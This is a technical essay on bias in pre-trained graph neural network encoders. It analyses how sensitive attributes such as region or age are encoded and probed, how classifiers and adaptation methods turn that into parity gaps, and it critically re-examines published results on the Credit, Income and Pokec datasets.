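It is also unclear whether the probe was reading the sensitive column itself, because neither the paper nor the instructions in its code repository, *Source code for WWW 2024 paper "Endowing Pre-trained Graph Models with Provable Fairness"*, say whether that column was an input. For Credit, the encoder probably did receive age. Zhang and colleagues list 13 features, the same number as in the FairVGNN experiments, where age was one of them. *Impact Of Missing Data Imputation On The Fairness And Accuracy* (2022) also lists age among Credit's features. If so, it is not surprising that age can be predicted from the vectors. There is no similar evidence about region in Pokec.

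### What the shifts show about the direction

We should expect a fall to 50% from any direction the probe relies on, so the fall is not strong evidence for $\alpha$. Suppose the probe uses a single coordinate, in which northerners average +1 and southerners −1, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. It guesses "north" whenever the coordinate is positive. The length of $\alpha$ is then 2, and shifting everyone north has the following effect.

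| Shift *t* | Northerners correct | Southerners correct | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 50% | 74% |
| 1 | 100% | 16% | 58% |
| 2 | 100% | 0% | 50% |

After a large enough shift, the probe predicts "north" for everyone and is correct for about half of them. Accuracy would end at a different level if the groups were unequal, as in the Credit dataset, where it would be 91% after a shift towards the larger age group and 9% after a shift away from it. Zhang and colleagues report 50% but don't say whether they balanced the groups.

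The comparison with other angles is a control, but a weak one. If the probe is linear, with weights $w$, then a shift along a vector $\alpha'$ changes its score in proportion to $w^\top\alpha'$. For a vector at angle $\theta$ to $\alpha$,

$$w^\top\alpha'=\cos\theta\;w^\top\alpha+\sin\theta\,\lVert\alpha\rVert\,w^\top n$$

where $n$ is a random vector of length 1 at right angles to $\alpha$. The last term averages out to zero over many random vectors. The average change in score is therefore 87% of the original at 30 degrees, 50% at 60 degrees and nothing at 90 degrees. These percentages are the same however well $\alpha$ matches the probe, provided that the two overlap at all. Even if $\alpha$ were 60 degrees away from $w$, and so only half as effective as the best direction, larger angles would still weaken the effect.

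The test shows that a direction computed from one set of people affects the probe's predictions about other people, so the groups' average difference is consistent and the probe uses it. This is useful to Zhang and colleagues, who use $\alpha$ to train an adapter that reduces bias. But the test doesn't show that $\alpha$ contains all, or even most, of the group information.

Adding the same shift to every person's vector removes no information, because the differences between people stay the same. A linear probe retrained on the shifted vectors could keep its old weights, adjust its threshold and recover its original accuracy.

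Representations can also reveal the group in ways that $\alpha$ does not capture. For example, they could have another coordinate in which northerners are always close to 0, while half of southerners are close to −3 and the other half to +3. Both groups average 0, so this coordinate contributes nothing to $\alpha$, and shifting along $\alpha$ leaves it unchanged. Yet a classifier that checks whether the value is near 0 could identify almost everyone's region.

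### Testing what remains

A better test would delete the part of each vector that lies along $\alpha$ and then train a new probe on the rest:

$$h_i'=h_i-\frac{\alpha^\top h_i}{\lVert\alpha\rVert^2}\,\alpha$$

The new probe should be nonlinear. After the deletion, both groups have the same mean vector, so a linear probe gives them the same average score. Because cross-entropy is convex, a linear probe can't achieve a lower loss on the people used to compute $\alpha$ than by giving everyone the same score. It would therefore do badly even if plenty of group information remained. A small neural network could detect patterns like the one in the extra coordinate.

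*FairSplit* (2026) ran a related test on images. It split a representation into a sensitive part and a supposedly fair part, then trained linear probes and neural networks with two hidden layers to predict the sensitive attribute. With a frozen CLIP model, the sensitive part predicted the attribute as well as the whole representation did. A linear probe on the fair part had a balanced accuracy of 50% to 64%, depending on the task. The fair part can therefore reveal the group even when the sensitive part is as informative as the whole representation.

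Comparing encoders on the same people can also help separate the encoder's contribution from the data's. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) used a random forest to predict sex from five pre-trained models' representations of brain scans. No person's scans appeared in both the training and test sets. Balanced accuracy ranged from 68% to 91% on one dataset and from 69% to 95% on the other, and the same models scored lowest and highest on both. Every model received the same scans, so the encoder must make a large difference to how easily a probe can predict sex. The models ranked differently on how easily someone could re-identify a person from the representations, which suggests that protecting against one risk may not protect against the other.

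For graphs, the most useful version of this comparison would be between each pre-trained encoder and the same architecture with random weights, with the sensitive column removed from the inputs. If the theory about link prediction is right, pre-training on that task should raise the probe's score on Pokec-z, where region strongly predicts friendship, but add little on the bail graph, where race barely predicts links.

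## How a downstream classifier picks up the signal

A representation can reveal someone's region without the final prediction depending on it. Pre-training encodes information in the vectors, and adaptation determines how much of it the predictions use.

### From the sensitive direction to the score

A linear classifier with weights $w$ gives each person the score $w^\top h+b$ and makes a positive prediction when the score exceeds a threshold. The difference between the two groups' mean scores is

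$$\mathbb{E}[w^\top h+b\mid s=1]-\mathbb{E}[w^\top h+b\mid s=0]=w^\top\big(\mathbb{E}[h\mid s=1]-\mathbb{E}[h\mid s=0]\big)=w^\top\alpha$$

The constant $b$ cancels, so the gap between the groups' mean scores depends only on $w$ and the sensitive direction $\alpha$, the difference between the groups' mean vectors. Freezing the encoder fixes $\alpha$, so a new classifier can change the gap only through $w$. If $w$ is perpendicular to $\alpha$, both groups have the same mean score, however different their vectors are.

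For example, suppose an encoder has two coordinates, and the means of two equally large groups differ by $\alpha=(0.2,\,1.0)$. Within each group, both coordinates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of −0.15. The scores of both classifiers below also have a standard deviation of exactly 1 within each group. With the threshold midway between the groups' mean scores, the parity gap is $2\Phi(|w^\top\alpha|/2)-1$.

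| Weights | $w^\top\alpha$ | Acceptance rates | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.2 | 54% and 46% | 8 points |
| (1, 0.3) | 0.5 | 60% and 40% | 20 points |

The second gap is about two and a half times the first, although the encoder is the same. The best possible probe would identify the group 70% of the time in both cases, because its accuracy does not depend on the task classifier.

The gap also depends on the threshold. If a lender uses the second classifier but sets the threshold two standard deviations above the midpoint, it accepts 4.0% of one group and 1.2% of the other. The parity gap is only 2.8 points, but the second group's acceptance rate is 30% of the first's. McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2017), in *Provably Fair Representations*, therefore consider the ratio of the two rates as well as the difference, and mention the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "80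 percent rule", which uses this ratio.

Equal mean scores don't guarantee equal acceptance rates either. *LEACE* (2023), which introduces a method for deleting a concept from representations, proves that when groups have equal mean vectors, a linear probe can't predict group membership better than a constant guess under any convex loss. But in the earlier example, northerners are close to 0 on one coordinate and southerners are split evenly between −3 and +3. There $w^\top\alpha=0$, yet a classifier that accepts everyone above 1.5 would accept half of the southerners and none of the northerners.

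### Information that goes unused

To test whether a language model uses a property its representations contain, researchers can delete the property and check whether the model gets worse at its main task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Amnesic Probing* with BERT, whose main task is predicting words. They trained a linear classifier to predict a grammatical property from BERT's vectors, deleted the directions the classifier relied on, and repeated this until no new classifier could do better than always guessing the most common class. They then measured how well BERT predicted words from the edited vectors. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

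| Property | Probe accuracy (majority-class rate) | Word prediction, unedited | Property deleted | Random directions deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92% (32%) | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 94% (86%) | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% (59%) | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83% (59%) | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could easily find phrase boundaries, but deleting that information did not hurt word prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use it in earlier layers instead. When they hid the word that BERT had to predict, deleting the phrase boundary information lowered accuracy by only 0.8 and 1.5 points.

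Later work found problems with the deletion method. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the test for three properties. The original method deleted between 240 and 779 directions. For two of the three properties, deleting the same number of random directions did more damage, so the fall in accuracy was not evidence that BERT used the property. Deleting only the differences between class means took 12 to 45 directions and passed the control every time. This criticism does not affect the phrase-boundary result, where the deletion did no damage. But that deletion might have removed too little. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) points out that a null result can also mean the procedure left too much of a redundant representation intact.

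The test is simpler for a frozen graph encoder with a linear classifier and two groups. Deleting the difference between class means is the same as deleting the part of each vector along $\alpha$, and no later layer can recover that part. In the worked example, this would reduce both parity gaps to zero, from 8 points for one classifier and 20 for the other. A drop in accuracy would be harder to interpret, because the deleted part can also contain information that the task needs.

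Predictions from a single encoder can vary widely in how unfair they are. In *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on medical records to predict patients' risk of death, then froze its internal representation. Using other patients from the same dataset, they trained a new classifier on that representation for each of ten tasks, such as predicting whether a patient would file an insurance claim for an injury. The sensitive attribute was whether the patient was over 70, and the records included age. They measured unfairness by adding the difference in false positive rates between the two age groups to the difference in false negative rates. It ranged from 0.03 for injuries to 0.58 for one set of metabolic conditions.

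Every task used the same encoder, so the encoder does not explain this range. Madras and colleagues also trained models directly on the records, separately for each task, and found a similar range of 0.02 to 0.51. Some of the small values may come from classifiers that rarely predicted a claim for anyone, which would make both differences small.

### When training puts weight on the group

The simplest linear classifier subtracts the average vector of people with negative labels from the average vector of people with positive labels and uses the result as its weights. Training it on different labels can produce both classifiers in the worked example. Suppose that people with positive labels average 1 higher in the first coordinate than people with negative labels, and that the second coordinate is related to the label only through group membership.

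If both groups have the same share of positive labels, people with positive and negative labels have the same average in the second coordinate, and the weights are (1, 0). Suppose instead that the label is positive for 65% of one group and 35% of the other. The first group then makes up 65% of people with positive labels and 35% of those with negative labels. Since the groups differ by 1.0 in the second coordinate, people with positive labels average 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.3 higher in it, and the weights are (1, 0.3). Group membership now helps predict the label, so a classifier trained only for accuracy will use it.

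When labels are scarce, a classifier can put weight on the group by chance. With 50 labelled people per class, the difference between the two classes' averages in the second coordinate has a standard error of 0.22, so even a task with equal label rates will often produce a weight of 0.2 or −0.2. If the weight is within one standard error of zero, the parity gap can be from 0 to 17 points, instead of the 8 points unlimited labels would give. With 5,000 people per class, the standard error falls to 0.02. Labelled friends provide less independent evidence than labelled strangers, because message passing has already blended their vectors. Scarce labels mainly make the gap unpredictable, but they also raise its average somewhat, because the gap is an absolute value and errors in favour of one group don't cancel those in favour of the other.

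Sometimes the task itself overlaps with the group. Let $\pi_g$ be the share of group $g$ with a positive label, and suppose that the groups have the same mean vector within each label, $m_1$ for positive people and $m_0$ for negative people. The overall difference between the groups is then

$$\alpha=(\pi_1-\pi_0)(m_1-m_0)$$

The sensitive direction $\alpha$ is a scaled-down copy of $m_1-m_0$, the direction that separates the labels. If the two groups have positive-label rates of 65% and 35%, and the label averages differ by 1 in the first coordinate only, $\alpha$ is (0.3, 0). A classifier with weights (1, 0) would then have a parity gap of 12 points, even though the encoder has learned nothing about the group beyond what the label implies. Making $w^\top\alpha$ zero also makes $w^\top(m_1-m_0)$ zero, which gives people with positive and negative labels the same average score.

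In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove this conflict in general and test it on image representations. They used LEACE to remove the mean difference between groups from four encoders' representations of celebrity photos, for 85 pairs of a task and a sensitive attribute. In all four, the attribute was still detectable among people with the same label. The stronger the association between the task and the attribute, the more an audit that ignored labels differed from one that compared people within each label. Deleting $\alpha$ can therefore remove information the task needs while leaving other information about the group.

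The groups may also differ within a label. If northerners post more about football than southerners in the same job, a classifier that predicts jobs from the posts will favour one region. Such differences affect the equal opportunity gap. Among people with positive labels, the groups' mean scores differ by $w^\top\alpha_+$, where $\alpha_+$ is the difference between the groups' mean vectors among those people only. As in the formula above, $\alpha$ can be long even when $\alpha_+$ is zero, so removing $\alpha$ is not a reliable way to reduce the equal opportunity gap.

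Regularisation, the penalty on large weights that developers use to prevent overfitting, can increase a classifier's relative reliance on the group. In ridge regression, which penalises the sum of squared weights, a penalty of $\lambda$ multiplies the weight on a direction with variance $v$ by

$$\frac{v}{v+\lambda}$$

when the directions are uncorrelated. Pre-training can make the sensitive direction one of the strongest in the representation. In the earlier link prediction example, the encoder set one coordinate to +0.92 for northerners and −0.92 for southerners, which gives it a variance of 0.85. Suppose another coordinate contains useful information about the task but has a variance of only 0.05. With a penalty of 0.1, the region coordinate keeps 89% of its weight and the task coordinate only 33%. The penalty cannot create a weight on region if region doesn't help predict the labels,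 but it can make an existing weight matter more. Rescaling both coordinates to the same variance before training would remove this effect.

### The best probe sets a limit

The accuracy of the best possible probe does limit the parity gap of every classifier that uses the same vectors. Suppose that a classifier accepts a share $r_1$ of one group and a smaller share $r_0$ of the other. Anyone could use its decisions to guess the group, by assigning everyone it accepts to the first group and everyone it rejects to the second. The balanced accuracy of this guess is

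$$\tfrac12\big[r_1+(1-r_0)\big]=\tfrac12\,(1+\Delta_{SP})$$

This can't exceed the balanced accuracy $B^*$ of the best possible probe, so

$$\Delta_{SP}\le 2B^*-1$$

McNamara et al. and Madras et al. prove versions of this result. The limit is tight because a malicious lender could use the best probe to decide whom to accept. In the worked example, $B^*$ is 70% and the limit is 40 points, well above the gaps of 8 and 20. The same argument works for the equal opportunity gap, using the best probe for people whose true label is positive.

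The formula needs balanced accuracy. A probe that always predicts the larger age group in Credit has an ordinary accuracy of 91%, which would give a limit of 82 points instead of the correct zero.

A probe's balanced accuracy is only a lower bound on $B^*$. A score of 80% proves that some classifier could have a gap of 60 points, but a score of 50% proves nothing, because a better probe might score higher. In the coordinate with southerners at −3 and +3, a linear probe's balanced accuracy of 50% would wrongly suggest that no parity gap is possible. A classifier that accepts everyone above 1.5 has a gap of 50 points, and a non-linear probe would show that the limit is close to 100 points.

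McNamara and colleagues point out that the people testing the data may also benefit from using a weak probe. They imagine a credit bureau that prepares data, a bank that uses it and a regulator that checks it for fairness. If the bank cares mainly about accuracy, it has an incentive to make the data look fair by testing it with a weak probe.

Restricting the encoder can put a firm limit on how unfair any downstream classifier can be. *FARE* (2022) uses a decision tree, which sorts people into a limited number of cells and gives everyone in a cell the same representation. The best probe guesses one group for each cell, so the developer can estimate its accuracy from a sample and calculate an upper bound on any classifier's unfairness that holds with high probability. A graph neural network can give every person a different vector, so this kind of counting doesn't work.

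Even a firm limit applies only to the population the developer measured. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves that no representation can guarantee statistical parity for every classifier on every possible population. If the mix of users or their friendships changes, the developer has to measure the limit again.

### What exact parity costs

A representation that reveals nothing about the group would guarantee a parity gap of zero, but it would also limit accuracy whenever the groups have different label rates. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that

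$$\mathrm{Err}_0+\mathrm{Err}_1\ \ge\ |\pi_1-\pi_0|-\Delta_{SP}$$

where $\mathrm{Err}_g$ is the error rate in group $g$. The reasoning is simple. If 65% of a group have positive labels and the classifier accepts 50%, it must be wrong about at least 15% of the group. With label rates of 65% and 35%, equal acceptance rates force the two error rates to add up to at least 30 points, so at least one group has an error rate of 15% or more. In the dataset of basketball and baseball players, where the rates are 92% and 7%, the sum would be at least 85 points.

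Zhao and Gordon tested this on the Adult census table, with gender as the sensitive attribute. In that table, 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women have incomes above $50,000. The researchers trained a neural network on the individual records, which include gender, without a graph or pre-training. An adversary model predicted gender from the network's last hidden layer, and they varied how heavily training penalized the network for the adversary's accuracy.

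| Weight of the adversary | Overall error | Sum of the groups' error rates | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 27.5 | 18.9 |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6 | 11.3 |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0 | 2.8 |

A weight of 5 reduced the parity gap by almost 16 points and raised the overall error by less than one point. Increasing the weight from 5 to 50 reduced the gap by only another 0.4 points and lowered accuracy by 3.5 points.

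The theorem explains little of this loss of accuracy. For a parity gap of 2.8 points, the groups' error rates must add up to at least 16.9 points, but they already added up to 27.5 without an adversary. Since the theorem didn't require any more errors, the heaviest adversary probably destroyed useful information as well. When label rates differ between groups, a nearly perfect classifier must lose some accuracy to approach parity, but the moderately accurate classifiers in this field may not have to.

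The theorem does not limit the equal opportunity gap in this way, since a perfect classifier has a gap of zero whatever the label rates. The theorem also defines an error as a prediction that differs from the recorded label. If the recorded labels reflect past discrimination, some of the errors that parity requires may correct for it.

### What each kind of adaptation can change

The four ways to adapt an encoder differ in which parts of this process they can affect.

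| Adaptation | What training changes | Can it remove group information from the vectors? | Can it add group information to them? | Does the limit from the original vectors still hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New classifier only | $w$ and the threshold | No | No | Yes |
| Adapter | A function of the frozen vectors | Yes | No, but it can make the information easier to use | Yes |
| Graph prompt | The encoder's inputs or messages | Yes | Yes | No |
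| Full fine-tuning | All the encoder's weights | Yes | Yes | No |

An adapter only receives the frozen vectors, so its output can't contain more information about the group than they do. If the adapter is a matrix $B$, it changes the sensitive direction from $\alpha$ to $B\alpha$, which can be shorter, longer or zero. Real adapters also include a non-linear function, which can make a hidden signal available to a linear classifier. Suppose one coordinate is −3 or +3 for southerners and near 0 for northerners, and both groups have the same average, so $\alpha$ is zero there. An adapter that converts both −3 and +3 to 3 would raise the southerners' average to 3 and leave the northerners' near 0. A linear classifier could then separate the regions almost perfectly. Training on task labels alone would encourage this if region helped to predict them, so Zhang and colleagues add a fairness objective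 when they train their adapter.

The simplest graph prompt adds the same trainable vector to everyone's features. In an encoder that averages over neighbours and has no activation functions, this would shift every representation by the same amount. The sensitive direction would stay the same, and the prompt would only move the classifier's threshold. With activation functions, a prompt can also change which group differences reach the classifier. Suppose a coordinate averages −2 for northerners and −1 for southerners just before a function that turns negative numbers into zero. Nearly everyone ends up with zero, so the difference disappears. A prompt that raises the coordinate by 3 changes the averages to 1 and 2, and the difference reappears. A prompt that lowers a coordinate far enough can erase an existing difference.

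Prompts can also vary from person to person or from link to link, which gives training more ways to suppress or strengthen the group signal. Yang and colleagues warn that learning prompts from biased data can make predictions less fair. In their tests, ordinary prompts widened the gaps in some cases and narrowed them in others.

Full fine-tuning has the most freedom, because it can change how the encoder processes the entire graph. The gradient of the loss shows which changes training encourages. For logistic regression on top of the encoder, let $p_i$ be the predicted probability that person $i$ has a positive label. If each labelled person's vector could move independently, one training step with learning rate $\eta$ would change it by $\eta\,(y_i-p_i)\,w$. Averaging within each group and subtracting gives the change in the sensitive direction:

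$$\eta\,\big[(\pi_1-\pi_0)-(\bar p_1-\bar p_0)\big]\,w$$

Here $\bar p_g$ is the average predicted probability in group $g$. Fine-tuning therefore pushes the gap in predictions towards the gap in the labels. If the labels differ by 30 points between the groups and the predictions by 10, fine-tuning widens the prediction gap, but if the labels don't differ, it narrows the gap.

Every change in this calculation is along $w$, so training does not directly remove group information that the classifier ignores. A real encoder uses the same weights for everyone, so changing them for one purpose also changes other parts of everyone's vectors. Zhang and colleagues list "catastrophic forgetting", in which the model loses what it learned in pre-training, among the drawbacks of fine-tuning. Forgetting could weaken the group signal too, but not selectively. After fine-tuning, a probe may therefore still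 identify the group even if the predictions have become fairer. A developer who wants to know the new limit on the parity gap has to probe the new vectors.

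## How large the disparities are after adaptation

Zhang and colleagues' results don't support their general conclusion that pre-trained graph models are more unfair than an ordinary GCN trained on the task's labels. On one dataset, the GCN was clearly more unfair. Later experiments found parity gaps of 1 to 10 points, but they mostly lack the comparisons needed to attribute those gaps to pre-training.

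### Three pre-trained models against a GCN

Zhang and colleagues compared DGI, EdgePred and GCA on four datasets, running each model five times. Every encoder was a GCN, pre-trained on the same graph used for the downstream task. They do not say whether the sensitive attribute was an input feature, though it probably was for Credit. The table gives the average gaps before debiasing, in percentage points, with standard deviations across runs.

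| Dataset | Gap | GCN | DGI | EdgePred | GCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | Parity | 13.3 ± 0.2 | 7.9 ± 2.2 | 7.9 ± 2.3 | 8.6 ± 1.0 |
| Credit | Equal opportunity | 12.7 ± 0.2 | 6.5 ± 2.8 | 6.7 ± 2.4 | 6.2 ± 0.9 |
| Income | Parity | 29.7 ± 1.4 | 23.1 ± 5.8 | 29.7 ± 3.2 | 21.5 ± 6.3 |
| Income | Equal opportunity | 33.5 ± 3.4 | 30.3 ± 7.6 | 35.8 ± 7.8 | 27.7 ± 9.1 |
| Pokec-z | Parity | 5.5 ± 0.7 | 4.7 ± 2.0 | 6.0 ± 3.0 | 7.7 ± 2.2 |
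| Pokec-z | Equal opportunity | 4.6 ± 0.3 | 3.0 ± 1.3 | 4.0 ± 2.5 | 4.8 ± 1.4 |
| Pokec-n | Parity | 3.2 ± 0.9 | 3.6 ± 3.1 | 2.5 ± 0.9 | 2.9 ± 2.6 |
| Pokec-n | Equal opportunity | 2.9 ± 1.0 | 5.0 ± 3.7 | 5.3 ± 2.7 | 3.2 ± 1.1 |

The pre-trained models have a larger parity gap than the GCN in 3 of 12 comparisons and a larger equal opportunity gap in 5 of 12. Averaged over the four datasets, all three have smaller gaps than the GCN by both measures. The claim that they are more unfair refers to a chart of only the two Pokec graphs. Those graphs account for seven of the eight cases in which a pre-trained model has the larger gap, but that is only seven of the 12 comparisons made on them across both measures.

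None of the eight differences is clearly larger than chance would produce. The strongest is in the parity gap on Pokec-z, where GCA's gap exceeds the GCN's by 2.2 points, or 2.1 standard errors. With five runs per model, a difference must be about 2.7 standard errors to be significant at the usual 5% level. On Credit, all six differences favour the pre-trained models, by roughly 5 to 15 standard errors.

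Even these standard errors are probably too small. The GCN's parity gap on Credit varied by only 0.15 points between runs. If each run had tested the model on a different random quarter of the clients, chance alone would have moved the gap by one to two points, because the smaller age group has so few people. The runs therefore probably used the same test clients, and the spread reflects only randomness in training. A difference of about 5 points on Credit is still hard to explain by chance, but the differences on Pokec become even less convincing.

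The two kinds of model differ most consistently in stability. The standard deviation is larger for the pre-trained model in 23 of the 24 comparisons and equal in the other. This matters in practice because a developer usually deploys a single trained model. On Pokec-n, a developer using DGI could easily get a parity gap of 7 points, which would be very unusual for the GCN.

The gaps are absolute values, so instability inflates their averages, as it does when labels are scarce. If the signed gap were normally distributed around zero, the standard deviation of the absolute gap would be about 75% of its mean. For the parity gaps of DGI and GCA on Pokec-n, it is almost 90%, so the favoured region may well have changed from run to run.

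The results also fit poorly with a simple reading of the theory. Knowing region reduces link-prediction loss by 0.144 nats in Pokec-z, while knowing age reduces it by only 0.003 in Credit. If this incentive to encode the attribute determined the final disparity, EdgePred, which trains on links, should have a much larger parity gap than the GCN on Pokec-z. Its gap there is 6.0 points, compared with 5.5 for the GCN, and on Pokec-n its gap is smaller than the GCN's. Either the classifier doesn't use most of the region information, or the GCN picks up about as much of it through message passing.

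### Smaller gaps from accepting more people

The favourable result on Credit has its own problem, because none of the four models is as accurate as approving every client. Approving everyone would be about 78% accurate, since that share of clients have the positive label, meaning they pay on time.

The published scores also make it possible to estimate how many people each model approves. The F1 score for the positive class is

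$$F=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

where $TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ are the shares of all clients who are true positives, false positives and false negatives. The last two add up to the error rate $E$. If a share $\pi$ of clients has the positive label, then

$$TP=\frac{F\,E}{2(1-F)},\qquad FP=E-\pi+TP$$

The F1 scores that Zhang and colleagues report must be for the positive class. They call them macro-F1, which is the average of the two classes' F1 scores, but macro-F1 can never exceed accuracy, and their scores on Credit do. The false positive rate below is the share of future defaulters whom the model approves.

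| Model on Credit | Accuracy | F1 | Clients approved (estimate) | False positive rate (estimate) | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 69.7% | 79.1 | 67% | 44% | 13.3 |
| EdgePred | 69.7% | 79.3 | 69% | 48% | 7.9 |
| DGI | 75.7% | 84.7 | 81% | 62% | 7.9 |
| GCA | 75.3% | 84.4 | 80% | 61% | 8.6 |
| Approve everyone | 78% | 88 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

DGI and GCA approve many more clients than the GCN, and this alone would narrow their gaps. If the GCN's scores follow a normal distribution in each age group, loosening its threshold until it approved 81% of clients would reduce its parity gap from 13 points to about 10. That reduction is at least half of the apparent benefit of DGI and GCA. EdgePred, however, approves almost the same share of clients as the GCN, so its smaller gap is the best evidence in the study that a pre-trained model can be fairer than a supervised one.

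The Income dataset may have a similar problem. If its F1 scores are also for the positive class, DGI and GCA predict a high income for 14 to 16 fewer people per hundred than the GCN does. Relatively few people in this dataset earn above $50,000, so fewer positive predictions leave less room for a gap between groups.

### When almost everyone is approved

Supervised models designed to be fair can reduce the disparities much further. In *FairGSE*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared their method with a plain GCN and seven debiasing methods. None of the models was pre-trained, and all were trained and tested on the same graph. The paper does not specify whether age was an input. The table shows some of the results on Credit.

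| Model | Accuracy | False positive rate | Parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 75.7% | 46.0% | 14.6 | 12.3 |
| DAB-GNN | 77.0% | 78.4% | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| FairGP | 78.0% | 84.7% | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| FairSIN | 77.9% | 99.8% | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| FairGSE | 75.1% | 41.5% | 5.1 | 3.4 |

FairSIN has the smallest gaps and better accuracy than the GCN, but it approves nearly everyone. Its false positive rate is 99.8%, so it turns away only about four of the roughly 1,650 future defaulters in the test set. Ye and colleagues describe this as classifying nearly all customers as defaulters, but since only 22% of clients default, the positive class must be those who pay. A lender would have no use for such a model, although it scores very well on accuracy and both fairness measures.

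FairSIN still ranks clients almost as well as the GCN, with an AUC of 72.0 against 74.1, but its threshold is so lenient that almost everyone passes. If a lender raised the threshold to reject more defaulters, the gap between age groups could return. A fairness comparison should therefore report the false positive rate, or compare models that accept the same share of people. *FairProp* warns more generally that a small measured disparity does not certify that a system is equitable.

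The problem is much less severe where the labels are balanced. On Pokec-n, where 51% of users have the positive label, the GCN has a false positive rate of 27%, and the debiasing methods have rates from 19% to 32%. On Pokec-z, one method, FairVGNN, reaches 59%, but with a standard deviation of 27 points across runs.

FairGSE reduces false positives by training a weight for every link to increase the graph's structural entropy, which is higher when messages spread more evenly between the groups. The experiment is more persuasive than the theorem, which needs some further assumption about the classifier. The theorem implies that when 22% of labels are negative and entropy is at its maximum, any classifier trained on the representations has a false positive rate of at most 18%. But a classifier that approves everyone has a false positive rate of 100% on any graph.

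In one ablation, Ye and colleagues removed the trainable link weights and kept a self-supervised contrastive objective with GraphCL's random alterations, while still training on labels. On Credit, the fairness gaps stayed fairly small but the false positive rate rose considerably. DGI and GCA show the same combination in the estimates above. Contrastive training may lead to lenient predictions on this dataset, but the ablation had no separate pre-training stage, so the resemblance could be a coincidence.

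### Four pre-training methods with few labels

Yang and colleagues tested adaptation with far fewer labels, using a 50-shot setting, which usually means 50 labelled people per class. They pre-trained a two-layer GCN in four ways, using the same graph for pre-training and the task. One of their baselines kept the encoder frozen and trained only a new classifier. The inputs apparently included sensitive columns such as gender and age, because they report how strongly their prompts suppress these columns. The table gives accuracy, the parity gap and the equal opportunity gap, averaged over three runs.

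| Pre-training | Credit | German | Pokec-n | Pokec-z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGI | 54.2 / 2.0 / 3.8 | 58.5 / 7.3 / 8.5 | 70.2 / 1.6 / 4.0 | 70.1 / 6.1 / 1.2 |
| GraphCL | 59.1 / 4.4 / 4.4 | 64.5 / 2.6 / 4.5 | 70.4 / 3.8 / 2.1 | 71.3 / 10.0 / 5.5 |
| GAE | 55.8 / 3.3 / 2.3 | 55.5 / 7.1 / 5.7 | 70.6 / 2.1 / 2.4 | 70.0 / 7.1 / 2.4 |
| BGRL | 55.0 / 3.6 / 2.9 | 63.3 / 9.6 / 7.2 | 70.1 / 4.4 / 2.2 | 70.3 / 1.1 / 6.3 |
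| Most common label for everyone | 78 / 0 / 0 | 70 / 0 / 0 | 51 / 0 / 0 | 54 / 0 / 0 |

The last row shows why the Credit and German results are of little use. On Credit, every classifier is at least 19 points less accurate than giving everyone the same answer, and only 4 to 9 points more accurate than tossing a coin. The four measured parity gaps range from 2.0 to 4.4 points, and the smallest is close to the average gap of about 1.8 points that coin tosses would produce. Random decisions would produce a gap that large because only about 540 of the roughly 6,000 clients in the test set are in the smaller age group.

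The German test set has only 200 people, so random decisions would produce an average gap of about 6 points. The four measured gaps average 6.7 points, so this table is not enough to conclude that GraphCL is fairer than BGRL on German.

DGI appears in both studies. Its parity gap on Credit is 2.0 points here and 7.9 in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, but its accuracy is also lower here, at 54% compared with 76%. Scarce labels mostly made the model worse at the task, so the smaller gap is not good evidence that they made it fairer.

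The Pokec classifiers are 16 to 20 points more accurate than always predicting the most common label. On Pokec-z, the parity gap ranges from 1.1 points for BGRL to 10.0 for GraphCL. The methods rank differently on the equal opportunity gap, where DGI is the fairest and BGRL the least fair.

False positives can explain how BGRL comes first by one measure and last by the other. Let $\delta_t$ be the signed difference between the regions' true positive rates and $\delta_f$ the difference between their false positive rates. If both regions have the same share $\pi$ of positive labels, then

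$$\Delta_{SP}=\big|\pi\,\delta_t+(1-\pi)\,\delta_f\big|$$

With $\pi=0.54$, BGRL's gaps imply that the false positive rates differ by at least 5 points in the opposite direction to the true positive rates. One region has the higher rate of positive predictions among people with positive labels and the other among people with negative labels, and the two differences almost cancel. For GraphCL, the false positive rates must differ by at least 15 points. The equal opportunity gap excludes false positives, so it does not capture most of GraphCL's disparity. These calculations are rough because they treat averages over three runs as results from a single model.

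It is hard to say how much of the variation on Pokec comes from the pre-training methods, because Yang and colleagues report no standard deviations and, with 50 labels per class, a classifier can rely on the group by chance. On both Pokec graphs, DGI has a smaller parity gap than GAE, and GAE has a smaller gap than GraphCL, which is mild evidence of a real difference. But BGRL has the smallest gap of the four on Pokec-z and the largest on Pokec-n.

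The classifier-only results may also be reported under the wrong setting. Those in the paper's 10-shot table match the 50-shot results to two decimal places in 47 of 48 cells. Classifiers trained on different numbers of people would almost never agree so closely. Someone probably copied one set of results into the other table, in which case we don't know how many labels the classifiers had.

Yang and colleagues did not include a supervised GCN either, so their results can't show whether pre-training widened the gaps.

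### Other comparisons

Using a supervised baseline from another paper would not help much. The table shows the parity gap of a plain GCN in three studies that use the same sensitive attributes.

| Dataset | Zhang and colleagues | Qian and colleagues | Ye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 13.3 | 11.5 | 14.6 |
| Pokec-z | 5.5 | 4.8 | 2.3 |
| Pokec-n | 3.2 | 7.8 | 1.7 |

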